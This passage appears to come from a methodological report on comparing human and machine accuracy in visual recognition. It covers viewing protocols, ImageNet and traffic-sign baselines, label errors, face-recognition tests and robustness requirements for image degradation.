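To find out how much the protocol matters, Kang and colleagues drew 96 questions from each of ten benchmark sets and reduced the options for each question to the right answer and one wrong one. They tested participants under four conditions, which combined two viewing times with two question orders. Participants saw the image either for 80 milliseconds, which is long enough to grasp the gist of a scene but generally too short to move the eyes, or for as long as they wanted. They read the question either before the image or only after it.

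The study had 153 participants. In the main experiment, 100 took part online and 20 in a laboratory, each answering 240 of the 960 questions. The other 33 answered a smaller set with the original answer options. Every question appeared in all four conditions, but no one saw the same question in more than one condition. Twenty vision-language models, which take images and text as input, answered the same 960 questions. The table shows the accuracy of the online participants.

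| Condition | Image shown for | Question first | Human accuracy (95% interval) | Models above people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse | 80 ms | No | 66.9% (65.3–68.7) | 13 of 20 |
| Cued glimpse | 80 ms | Yes | 68.7% (66.9–70.5) | 13 of 20 |
| Free viewing | No limit | No | 75.8% (73.9–77.5) | 7 of 20 |
| Guided search | No limit | Yes | 81.0% (79.4–82.5) | 6 of 20 |

Kang and colleagues report the counts of 13 for the glimpse and 6 for guided search. The other two counts follow from the models' accuracies, and one model scores only 0.1 points higher than the free viewers.

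Each interval is less than four points wide, but the glimpse and guided search are 14 points apart. Anyone who ran only one of these conditions would have a precise human score and no sign that another reasonable protocol gives a very different one. The gap ranges from 6.7 to 24.4 points across benchmarks. Unlimited viewing raised accuracy by 8.8 points when the question came after the image. Reading the question first added another 5.2 points for people with unlimited time but only 1.8 for those with 80 ms, presumably because knowing what to look for helps little without time to look. Widening the image from 2.5 to 6.7 inches added 2.7 points.

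Seven models score above people who glimpsed the image and below people who searched it, so a paper could report any of them as better or worse than humans. The strongest model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 93.5% and beat people in all four conditions, so the choice of condition affects only the size of its lead.

None of the four conditions is much like driving. People with unlimited time typically looked at an image for about two seconds. A car at 70 km/h travels roughly 40 m in that time, and a driver in an emergency may have less. But a driver has usually been watching the road already, while the participants saw each image without any preceding context.

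### Guessing, small details and the recommended protocol

Answer format also has a large effect. When Kang and colleagues restored the original options (about four per question on average) for 192 questions, accuracy fell from 73.6% to 57.8% under guided search and from 59.2% to 41.1% after a glimpse.

Most of this drop is probably due to fewer lucky guesses. If people either know the answer or guess at random, a score of 73.6% with two options means that they knew about 47% of the answers and guessed half of the rest correctly. A score of 57.8% with four options means that they knew about 44%. For the glimpse, the figures are 18% and 21%. People's knowledge hardly changed, but their scores dropped by 16 to 18 points, so a human score from a two-option test is no use for judging a model that chose among four. The differences between viewing conditions were still present after the format changed.

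Three of the ten benchmarks had a single published human score to check. On Winoground, which tests whether people can match captions to images, Kang and colleagues measured 87.5% under guided search, close to the published 89.5%. They couldn't reproduce the other two scores. They measured 82.5% on MMVP, where the published score was 95.7%, and 60.6% on V\*, where it was 98.95%.

These comparisons are approximate because the published scores cover each full benchmark in its original format. But the original formats should have made the published scores lower, since V\* had more than two options and MMVP gave credit only when a person answered both questions in a pair correctly. People scored 60.6% on V\*, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, probably because they couldn't see the answer. Its questions can depend on small details in large images, and participants had a fixed image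 size and no zoom. Most of the questions that strong models answered correctly and people missed came from V\* and two other sets, which together supplied only 30% of the questions.

This affects the count of six models that beat people under guided search. Replacing the V\* result with the published 98.95% raises the human average from 81.0% to about 84.8%, and two of the six models fall below it. The calculation is rough, but it shows that people can do better than they did under guided search.

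Kang and colleagues don't present it as a ceiling either. They recommend guided search as a standard reference because it best matches how models take these tests, and because participants agreed with one another most in that condition. People and models should have the same questions, options and scoring rules. If a benchmark depends on fine detail, researchers should let people zoom in or see the image at full resolution, or else label the human score as limited by the display. They should report the following details:

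- exposure time and question order
- image size, resolution and viewing distance
- answer format
- the number of participants per question and how far they agreed

The protocol has had only limited testing so far. All participants were adults fluent in English, all questions were multiple choice, and each question in the main study had only four to nine online responses per condition.

### Separating ability from the conditions of the test

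People who miss a detail because the screen is too small may easily recognise it when they can see it. Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), describes such cases using a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. Infants know something about gravity, since they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface, but they still drop toys because their hands are clumsy.

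Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons fairer. Researchers can give machines human limitations, for example by passing images through a model of the retina before they reach the network. They can also give people the limitations of machines, such as having to choose a label from a fixed list. Under that constraint, some networks confidently label patterns of visual noise as objects such as a crossword puzzle. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels too, people's choices matched the network's more often than chance would predict. Finally, when identical tasks would be unfair, researchers can give people and machines different tasks suited to each.

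In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested an apparent difference in this third way. Earlier researchers had cropped and blurred photographs until people could no longer recognise the object. At the last step, the share of people who recognised it fell by 0.71, while the networks' recognition rate fell by only 0.14. The researchers concluded that networks lacked features critical to human recognition, but they had chosen the crops by testing people. When Funke and colleagues repeated the search with a network choosing the crops, its confidence in the right answer fell by 0.99 at the last step, which showed that the network also depended on small details, though different ones from those people used.

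Their other experiments show why equal scores are weak evidence of equal ability. They trained a network to tell whether an image contained a closed outline. On new images of the same kind, the network scored 99.95% and people scored 88%. When the lines changed colour, the network's accuracy fell almost to chance, but people still scored about 90% when the lines were white instead of black. This kind of error is more worrying for a safety claim, because the original comparison would have favoured the network by 12 points.

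A conclusion drawn under fair conditions may still not hold for other networks. Firestone pointed to one difference between humans and networks that seemed to remain after every adjustment. Several networks couldn't learn to judge whether two shapes were the same, in one case even after a million training images. Funke and colleagues then trained a larger standard network to high accuracy on such problems with 28,000 images. Firestone had rightly limited the claim to the networks in question. Funke and colleagues recommend stating exactly which tasks and conditions a conclusion covers, and in their checklist they also warn against treating the human way of solving a task as the only one.

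In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) recommend that researchers allow for differences between human and machine cognition, match the trials given to humans and machines, and follow the normal practices of psychology. These include a pilot study, attention checks, fair pay, and participants from outside the research team. Cowley and colleagues note that poor reporting affects even well-known results, including a claim of superhuman image classification that rests on one human annotator.

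One study tried out its own methodological advice on a task in which 134 people and a network had to recognise a new class of object after a single example. The objects were computer-generated nonsense shapes, so everyday experience wouldn't help people, and blurred reminders meant they had less to remember. On easy trials, people and the network had similar accuracy for classes with five examples (94.6% and 92.7%). For the class with one example, people scored 95.8% and the network 54.4%. Because the conditions were similar, the gap can reasonably be attributed to learning from a single example, although people may instead have matched the blurred reminders to the new object.

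### Matching the conditions of the real job

Removing everyday experience makes sense in a study of learning, but it would ruin a comparison between a pedestrian detector and a driver. Cowley and colleagues describe how drivers use what they know about streets and signs to anticipate where pedestrians will appear. This knowledge affects how many pedestrians drivers notice, and so does distraction. A developer who wants to know what would happen if a machine took over has no reason to remove either.

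Whether a comparison is fair to humans is mostly a separate question from whether a detector would improve safety. A detector that outperforms people in a test only because they are tired would still outperform drivers on the road, provided those drivers are as tired. Cowley and colleagues advise researchers to avoid unnecessary fatigue in most studies, but accept that it may be of interest when testing whether algorithms do better on tiring tasks. Firestone likewise separates the question of whether machines process images as people do from the engineering goal of building them.

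Some good practices in psychology can undermine a safety comparison. Cowley and colleagues suggest leaving out trials so difficult or frustrating that participants might give up, but on a road those may be the cases that matter most. Attention checks have a similar drawback. Kang and colleagues excluded one person whose median response time was a tenth of a second, which is sensible when measuring what people can see, but drivers on real roads include inattentive people.

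Tests also tend to contain far too many targets. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets when a target appears in at most one trial in ten. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that the effect also occurs in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers, and that it is hard to reduce. *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* cites earlier studies in which drivers missed rare hazards more often than common ones, even though road hazards, unlike targets in a still image, can develop in a split second.

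People will probably find a larger share of pedestrians in a test where half the images contain one than they would on a quiet road. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets become rare, people's hits and false alarms both fall, because they become less willing to say that a target is present. It also reports that they look at fewer objects. A detector with a fixed threshold gives an image the same score however rare pedestrians are. A test with a realistic number of pedestrians has to count false alarms as well as hits, because comparing hit rates alone would count the extra misses against people and give them no credit for the fewer false alarms.

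People may also respond more slowly when hazards are rarer. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants heard a warning as a hazard appeared in a road video. They took 0.28 seconds on average to respond when every trial contained a hazard, and 1.67 seconds when half did. At 70 km/h, a car travels 27 m in the extra 1.39 seconds. The two figures come from separate experiments that differed in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

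Results from tests under poor working conditions may no longer hold when the conditions improve, which is a good argument against always reproducing the conditions of the job. If radiologists lose to software only at the end of a long shift, a hospital could buy the software or shorten the shift. A test of rested radiologists would help it choose. The opposite mistake, which Buckner calls "anthropofabulation" in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, is to compare machines with people at an imagined best.

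The right conditions for testing people depend on what the developer wants the score for. The equalised tests described by Firestone and by Funke and colleagues are best for studying whether a network sees as people do. If human judgement replaces a missing specification, as in the rule that a component should detect whatever a human can, people should have all the time and magnification they need, because the requirement will exclude any target they miss. If the machine will replace drivers, the human scores should come from drivers in realistic traffic, with realistic distractions and very few hazards.

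That last kind of comparison is hard to combine with the paired tests described earlier. A driver sees continuous movement through the windscreen, while the detector receives frames from its own camera. Showing those frames to people at a desk means that people and detector get the same images, but it also gives people the camera's blind spots and blur, which they wouldn't have in the car. A developer can instead pair the results by scene, testing the driver's direct view and the detector's camera frames on the same staged event. McNemar's test works equally well on scenes and images, but staging 2,000 scenes takes far more work than labelling 2,000 images.

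## Comparisons on fixed image collections

Staging thousands of road scenes is expensive, so most comparisons with people use a fixed, published collection of labelled photographs. Two of these collections, one of German traffic signs and the other (ImageNet) of many kinds of objects and animals, helped make "better than human" a common claim in the 2010s.

### Traffic signs and the best of eight people

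In *Man vs. Computer*, Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012) report the results of a 2011 competition to classify traffic signs. They cut the images from about ten hours of daytime video they had recorded on German roads. The test set has 12,630 images of 43 types of sign, but only 421 different physical signs, because each one appears 30 times, at different distances as the car approached it.

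The study measured human performance in two ways. In one experiment, 32 people classified about 400 images each, together covering the test set once, and averaged 98.84%. In the other, eight people classified the same 500 practice images, and the best of them then classified the whole test set over several sessions, scoring 99.22%. The winning program, a committee of neural networks, scored 99.46%, making about 68 errors compared with the person's 98 (McNemar's test, p = 0.014). The same person significantly outperformed every other program.

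The p-value is too low because the test treats 30 pictures of the same sign as independent. By the design effect formula, an intraclass correlation of just over 0.02 would raise the p-value above 0.05. The true correlation is almost certainly higher, since a single overexposed right-of-way sign caused more than 15% of the committee's errors.

Over 70% of the person's errors were on speed-limit signs, especially in images too small to show the digits clearly. In images more than 45 pixels across, the person made no mistakes. The committee did worse than the person on warning signs, blue mandatory signs and signs with a unique shape, and its accuracy fell for the nearest signs, which motion often blurred. The person's errors are probably less worrying for driving, because a driver who can't read a distant speed limit will usually read it a second later.

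The test also left out some of the hardest parts of reading road signs. The images were already cropped, so neither the people nor the systems had to find the sign. Stallkamp and colleagues labelled 70 types of sign but kept only the 43 with enough examples, which excluded the rarest.

A later network has reached 99.71%, or about 37 errors, on the leaderboard of the Institut für Neuroinformatik. The human score listed there is the 32-person average of 98.84%, so a program could beat it while making almost one and a half times as many errors as the best person.

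### One annotator's 5% error on ImageNet

In ImageNet's best-known test, a model assigns each photograph to one of 1,000 classes. The contest organisers scored entries by top-5 error, the share of images for which none of a model's five guesses matches the label. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) estimated human top-5 error at 5.1%. GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time, had an error of 6.8% on the same images.

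The 5.1% came from one annotator, who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500. A second annotator practised on 100, labelled 258 and got 12.0% of them wrong, compared with 5.8% for GoogLeNet on the same images. The network's error rate was therefore somewhat higher than the first annotator's and about half the second's.

Early in 2015, He and colleagues announced in the title of a paper that their network had surpassed human-level performance on ImageNet. The well-known human error rate came from one annotator, who labeled 1,500 images. Its 95% interval, 4.1% to 6.3%, accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of images. The other annotator's error rate differed by seven percentage points.

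People made mistakes on this test mainly because they confused similar animals, forgot that a suitable class existed among the 1,000, or had too few examples to learn from (13 per class). The two annotators' answers also overlapped surprisingly little. On a sample of 204 images, an "optimistic" human, counted as right whenever either annotator was, would have an error of 2.4% (about five images), compared with 4.9% (about ten) for GoogLeNet.

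### Five people with a 400-page guide

In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison with far more preparation. Three of them first marked each of the 182,597 distinct answers that 72 models had given on 40,683 images as right or wrong. A photograph labelled "desk" may also show a screen and a mug, so they accepted several answers where appropriate. Of the original ImageNet images, 18.2% had more than one correct label.

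They then scored multi-label accuracy, which allows one guess per image and counts it as correct if it matches any accepted answer. Top-5 scoring is too lenient for fine distinctions. ImageNet has five classes of turtle, so a model that recognises a turtle can name all five and be marked correct without telling them apart.

Five of the paper's authors served as the human participants. They trained on a separate set of images, wrote a 400-page guide to the classes and consulted a dog-show judge. Each then labelled 2,000 images, half from the original collection and half from a rebuilt version of it, and could refer to 100 example images per class. The labelling took a median of 36 hours.

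| Multi-label accuracy | Original images | Rebuilt set | Original, objects only | Rebuilt, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (an older network) | 84.2% | 75.7% | 82.5% | 72.8% |
| Best model | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| Lowest of five people | 91.9% | 91.1% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Average of five people | 95.2% | 94.6% | 98.4% | 97.9% |
| Highest of five people | 97.3% | 96.7% | 99.1% | 99.8% |

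The best model matched the average person's accuracy on the original images. On the rebuilt set it was five percentage points behind overall and nearly nine points behind on objects. All five people misclassified the same ten images, which showed nine dogs and a monkey. All 72 models misclassified the same 27 images, 19 of which showed objects, such as a cup and a nail. A developer of a pedestrian detector should care much more about errors on objects than about errors on dog breeds, but an overall score counts both equally.

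The five participants were researchers who trained for weeks, so they don't represent the public, and three of them had helped write the answer key. Those three stayed away from the data for six months before training, and the two who hadn't worked on the original key also beat the best model. On the original images, McNemar's test of the best person against the best model gave p = 0.037, which is weak evidence after choosing the best of five people and the best of 72 models. The evidence is much stronger on the rebuilt set, where even the second-lowest scorer beat the model with p = 0.0002.

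### Why accuracy fell on the rebuilt test set

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, following the original ImageNet process as closely as they could. Even the best models were 11 percentage points less accurate on the new images than on the original ones, using the usual single-label score.

Test-set reuse was the obvious possible explanation. Researchers had compared models on the same ImageNet images for years and built on the ones that scored well, some of which would have done so partly by luck. If 100 unrelated models all had a true error rate of 4%, the luckiest would have a measured error rate of about 2.9% on a test set of 2,000 images, but about 4% on a new test set. Luck has a smaller effect on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. At a true error rate of 10%, it would lower the measured error rate of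 the luckiest of 100 models by only about a third of a percentage point, although years of tuning to the same images could lower it further.

If reuse of the old test set had caused the drop in accuracy, the newest models should have lost the most, because their designers had the most opportunity to tune them to those images. Recht and colleagues found that newer models lost less. The ranking of models hardly changed, and each point of improvement on the old set came with more than one point on the new set. This is reassuring for large public benchmarks, but much less so for a company that tunes a detector against the same few hundred night-time images every week.

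Ambiguous images explain part of the drop. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) found that about 48% of the new images had several valid labels, compared with 16% of the originals. The two figures come from different relabelling efforts, and an earlier check of 1,000 images found a much smaller gap, with 34.4% for the new images and 30.0% for the originals. When Shankar and colleagues accepted every valid label, models still lost 5 to 8 points.

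All five people scored within one percentage point of their original accuracy, so the new images weren't noticeably harder for humans. The models' remaining loss in accuracy seems to come from a distribution shift so subtle that no one has fully described it. A model that matches people on one test set can therefore do clearly worse than them on another that was meant to be the same.

### When the answer key is wrong

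ImageNet's creators found candidate photographs by searching for each class by name, then asked annotators whether each photograph contained an object of that class. Annotators can easily approve a poor label when asked this way, so the search results largely determined the labels. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found that for more than 70% of images, annotators also approved some other label at least half as often as the official one.

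Wrong labels can reverse a comparison. In the running example, the component is scored as making 60 errors on 2,000 street images and the human as making 80. Suppose that 60 of the labels (3%) are wrong. The human answers all 60 of those images correctly, and the scorer marks each answer as an error. The component answers 40 of them correctly and repeats the labellers' mistake on the other 20. With the labels corrected, the human has 20 errors and the component has 40.

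| | Human | Component |
|---|---|---|
| Real mistakes marked as errors | 20 | 20 |
| Correct answers marked as errors | 60 | 40 |
| **Measured errors** | **80** | **60** |
| Real mistakes marked as correct | 0 | 20 |
| **Real mistakes in total** | **20** | **40** |

If the component and the human make their real mistakes on different images, this scenario reproduces every count in the original comparison and the p-value of 0.01. But the component is actually one point behind the human, and appears one point ahead only because it agrees with the labellers when they are wrong. Depending on where the 60 wrong labels fall, its true advantage could be anywhere from −3 to +3 points. The confidence interval of 0.2 to 1.8 doesn't account for this uncertainty, and a larger test set with the same kind of labels wouldn't reduce it.

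Checking this comparison requires reviewing only the 60 images on which the component and the human disagreed. Where they gave the same yes-or-no answer, changing the label changes both error counts equally, so the difference between them stays the same. A new panel could review the 60 images in an afternoon, ideally without knowing which answers came from the component.

Models pick up the habits of ImageNet's labellers. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) collected new human labels and found that recent models' gains were substantially smaller on these than on the original labels. They also found that some models now predicted the new labels better than the original labels did. Northcutt and colleagues (2021) estimated label error rates across several popular benchmarks and concluded, in the words of their title, that such errors "destabilize" the benchmarks.

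The most thorough correction so far is *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, August 2026), in which seven trained annotators relabeled all 50,000 validation images with help from AI models. They judged about 12% of the original labels wrong and found that a third of the images had several valid labels. The wrong labels include those of 1,886 images that show none of the 1,000 classes.

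The new labels also changed the gaps between models. EVA-02, trained with ImageNet's own labels, scored 91.3% on the old labels, and GPT-5.4, a general-purpose OpenAI model, scored 72.5%. On the new labels they scored 91.4% and 77.6%, so the gap shrank by five points. Where an image showed a single class and the old label was wrong, GPT-5.4 was right 46% of the time and EVA-02 36%. The new labels may also be biased, because the annotators saw suggestions from other models while they worked, which Volkov and colleagues concede may have influenced them.

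They didn't score any people on the corrected test, so we can't tell from it whether current models beat humans at ImageNet. But the work suggests that ordinary labellers are no longer good enough to judge the models' answers. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier part of the project, in which annotators were shown difficult images where GPT-4o, an older model, disagreed with them. In about half of these cases, the annotators accepted the model's answer or added it to their own.

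### Checking only the failures

Many reviewers look only at the images a model was marked wrong on, because there are fewer of them. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan and colleagues did this for the best models of 2022, which scored more than 97% on multi-label ImageNet. Nearly half of the supposed mistakes were correct, while 40% were obviously wrong to human reviewers. The reviewers collected 68 of the serious mistakes into a test set called ImageNet-Major.

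A review like this can only raise a model's score, because reviewers don't check the images on which the model agreed with a wrong label, like the 20 in the table above. For a fair comparison, they have to check the human's failures in the same way.

A related problem is that collecting a model's failures to make a harder test also collects label errors. If a model is truly wrong on 3% of images and another 3% have wrong labels that it doesn't reproduce, half the images in a test set built from its apparent failures will be mislabeled. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimated that about 39% of the labels in one part of ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that models find difficult, are wrong. The estimate relies on one annotator and has an interval of 30% to 49%, but even 30% would make the set useless for a close comparison. Safety teams have good reasons to collect difficult cases, but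 they need to recheck the labels.

Volkov and colleagues also estimated how many labels in the rebuilt ImageNet set are wrong. They took images on which two quite different models agreed and measured how often the label differed from theirs. The rate was 11.2% on the rebuilt set and 4.7% on the original images with corrected labels. They concluded that at least 436 of the 10,000 new labels are wrong. This assumes that the models are equally reliable on both sets, which is doubtful given how much accuracy other models lost on the new images. Some of the 436 labels may also be valid but incomplete, since the rebuilt set allows only one label per image.

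### Faces, where records give the answer

ImageNet's labels are human opinions, so a model gets no credit for correctly identifying something that people miss. But in face matching, researchers can use records to determine whether two photographs show the same person, however alike the faces look, so a component can be right even when every human is wrong.

In *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) gave the same difficult face-matching test to several groups of people and to four neural networks built between 2015 and 2017. The people included forensic examiners, who write reports for courts, and reviewers, who make faster decisions on matters such as visas. They also included fingerprint examiners, students and "super-recognisers", who have a natural talent for recognising faces.

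David White, one of the researchers, says in UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018) that students made errors more than 30% of the time on average, and the professionals less than 10%. Individuals varied greatly within every group. The newest network scored above the median forensic examiner, but nine of the 87 professionals and three of the 12 super-recognisers had the highest possible score.

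The researchers also averaged people's ratings of how likely the two faces were to match. Two examiners together were more accurate than one, and an examiner paired with the best network was more accurate still. White reports that this combination had perfect accuracy on the test. The mixed pair probably did better because an examiner and a network share fewer mistakes than two examiners do.

How people express doubt also affects the average of their ratings. *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (Hahn, Tang and colleagues, 2022) found that examiners used the whole seven-point scale from "different" to "same", while super-recognisers mostly gave highly confident answers. Averaging the raw ratings would therefore give super-recognisers more weight, even if they were no more accurate. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, seven super-recognisers scored 97% on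 another difficult matching test, forensic examiners 90% and students 82%. The difference between super-recognisers and examiners wasn't significant, but with only seven super-recognisers this is little evidence that the groups are equally accurate.

### What NIST's face tests still find difficult

NIST, the US standards institute, continually tests face-recognition algorithms at a much larger scale. The main data set in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) had 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on photographs the developers never see. This limits test-set reuse, although developers can still learn something from each published score.

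Facial recognition algorithms have improved quickly. By 2018, at least 30 developers had algorithms that beat the best one from late 2013, according to NIST. In 2023, the leading algorithm found the right person among 12 million mugshots 99.88% of the time, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. That algorithm's developer, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), announced another top result in an August press release.

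Patrick Grother of NIST wrote in *Face Recognition* (June 2026) that a search with a recent leading algorithm will always succeed if the person is in the database, the stored photograph isn't too old, and the new image is unmanipulated and reasonably clear. When the stored photographs dated from people's early teens, ten years before the search, one 2024 algorithm missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men, though some other algorithms did much better.

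The false match rate also depends on who is in the photographs. For one algorithm at a fixed threshold, the rate among men aged 20 to 35 ranged from about 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,550, depending on where they were born. Identical twins remain a problem for face recognition in general.

Even records contain errors. Some people appear in the mugshot database under two identities, so the test counts a correct match between their photographs as a false alarm. In an earlier round, NIST (2021) found that the test images included tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and photographs hanging on walls. Correcting for these images lowered the miss rates of all the algorithms. Such errors add noise and matter more as algorithms improve, but they don't systematically favour human judgement the way ImageNet's labels do.

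Grother considers algorithms far superior to people at matching strangers' faces, especially when the people are tired, hurried or untrained. People may still be better with familiar faces and twins, or at ruling out a match because of a small feature, such as a mark visible in only one photograph. The NIST tests evaluate only algorithms, so the evidence about people comes from much smaller studies like that of Phillips and colleagues.

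In police investigations, the algorithm usually returns a fixed number of candidates for a reviewer to check, even when the person being sought isn't in the database. Its false alarm rate in those cases is therefore 100%, and only the reviewer can prevent a mistake. Such mistakes have led to wrongful arrests. In Phillips and colleagues' experiment, the examiner and the network judged each pair separately before anyone combined their ratings. But a police reviewer sees only faces that the algorithm has selected for their resemblance to the suspect. In a 2015 study that White describes, ordinary people reviewing such lists made the wrong decision half the time, and 40% of the time they picked the wrong person.

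## Controlled experiments with degraded images

To measure how quickly a detector gets worse as conditions do, researchers take clear photographs and add noise, blur, frost or darkness in steps. A fixed collection of street photographs can't show this, because each one records a single level of light, fog and blur. People and models judge the same degraded images, and the researchers plot accuracy against the amount of degradation. They know what each photograph showed even when the degraded version is unreadable, and any loss of accuracy comes from the degradation because nothing else changed.

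Hu and colleagues proposed the rule that a component should cope with any change that doesn't affect people. They used an experiment of this kind to turn the rule into a test with a pass mark.

### Measuring the change that people see

The settings of an image filter are a poor measure of degradation. The same increase in brightness can make a car easier to see in a dark photograph and wash out a photograph that was already bright. Hu and colleagues therefore measure the visual change, Δv, between the original image and the altered one by combining two existing measures of image quality. VSNR estimates whether people can see the change, and is infinite if they can't. VIF estimates how much of the original's visual information survives. It equals 1 for a perfect copy and exceeds 1 if the change improved the image.

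Δv = 0 if VSNR = ∞ or VIF > 1

Δv = 1 − VIF otherwise

In their illustrations, a photograph with altered brightness has a visual change of 0.507 and a badly blurred one 0.985.

To choose realistic image changes, the researchers started from a published checklist of 1,470 hazards for computer vision and kept the 954 that a change to a single image can represent. They then matched these to available image filters and selected eight: contrast, brightness, defocus blur, frost, random speckle (Gaussian noise), JPEG compression and two kinds of colour change.

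### The human-tolerated range

About 2,000 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each photograph appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patch of visual noise, and the participant then said whether the photograph had shown a car. The short exposure was meant to make the comparison with a network fair, though human scores depend heavily on viewing time. Each of the eight changes had 1,000 pairs of original and altered images. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph, and five people judged every image, giving 40,000 judgements of altered images and as many of originals.

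Hu and colleagues sorted the altered images by visual change, smoothed the results, and looked for the point at which people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals. They call this limit t_c, and the range below it is the human-tolerated range. A second limit, t_p, is the point at which people's answers stop matching the ones given for the original, whether those were right or wrong. For frost, t_c is 0.84 and t_p is 0.91. These limits apply only to similar images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny low-resolution photographs, both limits for frost are 0.61.

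The order of the two frost limits is odd. People can't become less accurate without changing some of their answers, so consistency should fall at least as early as accuracy. This is probably because each limit marks where a decline became statistically detectable, which may be well after it began.

### Two requirements and a worked check

The correctness-preservation requirement says that the component must be at least as accurate on altered images within the tolerated range as on the originals:

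m(f, f\*, P_T,tc) ≥ m(f, f\*, P_X)

Here f is the component, f\* is the ground truth, and m is a performance measure such as accuracy. P_X denotes the original images, and P_T,tc denotes images altered by up to t_c.

The prediction-preservation requirement concerns s, the share of images on which the component gives the same answer before and after the change:

s(f, P_T,tp) ≥ s(f, P_T,ε)

The reference on the right is the component's consistency on barely altered images, those in the lowest 5% of visual change. Engineers can check this requirement without ground-truth labels, which is useful because nobody labels the images a car records on the road.

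Hu and colleagues illustrate the correctness and consistency requirements with the network ResNet50 and three photographs. The network is right on one of the three originals and on two of six versions with altered brightness. Its accuracy is 33% on both sets, so it meets the correctness requirement. It fails the consistency requirement because it keeps its original answer on all three of the least altered versions but on only five of the six overall.

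The example also shows that a network can satisfy the correctness requirement while being wrong about two images in three, because the rule compares the network's accuracy on degraded images with its own accuracy on clear ones. Human performance determines only the range of image changes. A safety case would therefore need a separate minimum for accuracy on clear images.

To test networks on Gaussian noise, Hu and colleagues drew 200 batches of 50 photographs, with replacement, and added noise within the tolerated range. ResNet50's average accuracy at recognising cars fell from 99.53% on the originals to 99.08% on the noisy versions, a drop of 0.0045 with a standard deviation of 0.0061. To pass with 95% confidence, the drop plus 1.645 standard deviations must be zero or less. ResNet50 fails because 0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061 = 0.0145. It also fails on consistency, where the sum is 0.0011 + 1.645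 × 0.0045 = 0.0085. None of the 13 networks they tested met the requirements at this level of confidence.

Failing this check means only that a network hasn't been shown to comply. ResNet50's drop in accuracy is smaller than its standard deviation, so the true drop could be zero. The check works like a non-inferiority test with a margin of zero, and a network with no true drop would pass at most about one time in twenty. The sizes of the drops are more informative than the 13 failures. One network trained on CIFAR-10 lost eight percentage points when the contrast changed, which is a serious weakness. ResNet50 lost less than half a point to image noise, although that roughly doubled its error rate.

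The result also depends on the batch size. The standard deviation measures how much batches of 50 images differ from one another, so drawing larger batches reduces it but drawing more batches doesn't. One network exceeded the consistency requirement for frost by 0.0027. If its standard deviation with batches of 50 were 0.0045, as ResNet50's was for noise, it would fail, but it would pass with batches of 500. The standard bootstrap avoids this choice because each resample is the same size as the original sample.

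### Fewer participants, stricter limits

The tolerated range ends where the drop in human accuracy becomes statistically significant, so it depends on how many judgements the researchers collect. Suppose people recognise 95% of clear images, and their accuracy falls by one percentage point for every 0.1 of visual change beyond 0.5. The table shows roughly where the limit would fall with different amounts of data. The last column uses a different rule, explained below.

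| Judgements per interval of visual change | Smallest significant drop | Limit by Hu and colleagues' rule | Limit with a one-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2.3 points | 0.73 | None |
| 2,500 | 0.7 points | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| 25,000 | 0.2 points | 0.52 | 0.58 |

Hu and colleagues had 5,000 judgements of altered images for each change, which would be 250 per interval if they used 20 intervals. With 250 judgements per interval, the limit in the invented example is 0.73, where people have already lost 2.3 points. The component must lose none over the same range. A small human experiment therefore makes the requirement harder for the component to meet, for reasons unrelated to safety.

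The mistake is to treat the absence of a significant drop as evidence of no drop. A better rule, borrowed from non-inferiority testing, would end the range at the largest change for which the data rule out a human loss of more than, say, one point. Under this rule, 250 judgements per interval would be too few to establish any range. With more data, the limit would rise towards 0.6, where people have lost one point. The component should then get the same one-point allowance.

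Hu and colleagues checked whether their limits were stable by drawing two random subsets, each with 60% of the images. The human accuracy curves from the subsets matched those from the full experiment. This is weak evidence of stability, because every image in a subset is also in the full set. They also counted curves as matching when the confidence intervals overlapped, which has the same flaw as the limits themselves.

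### Two larger studies with opposite results

A later experiment dropped the significance threshold and compared people and networks over the whole range of visual change. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested 21 networks and 7,718 online participants on 14 kinds of image corruption. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories. For both people and networks, robustness is the average accuracy as visual change goes from 0 to 1, with every level weighted equally, which is the area under the accuracy curve.

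To compare a network with people, Shen and colleagues use the following index:

human-relative index = 1 − (area by which people lead the network) / (area under people's curve)

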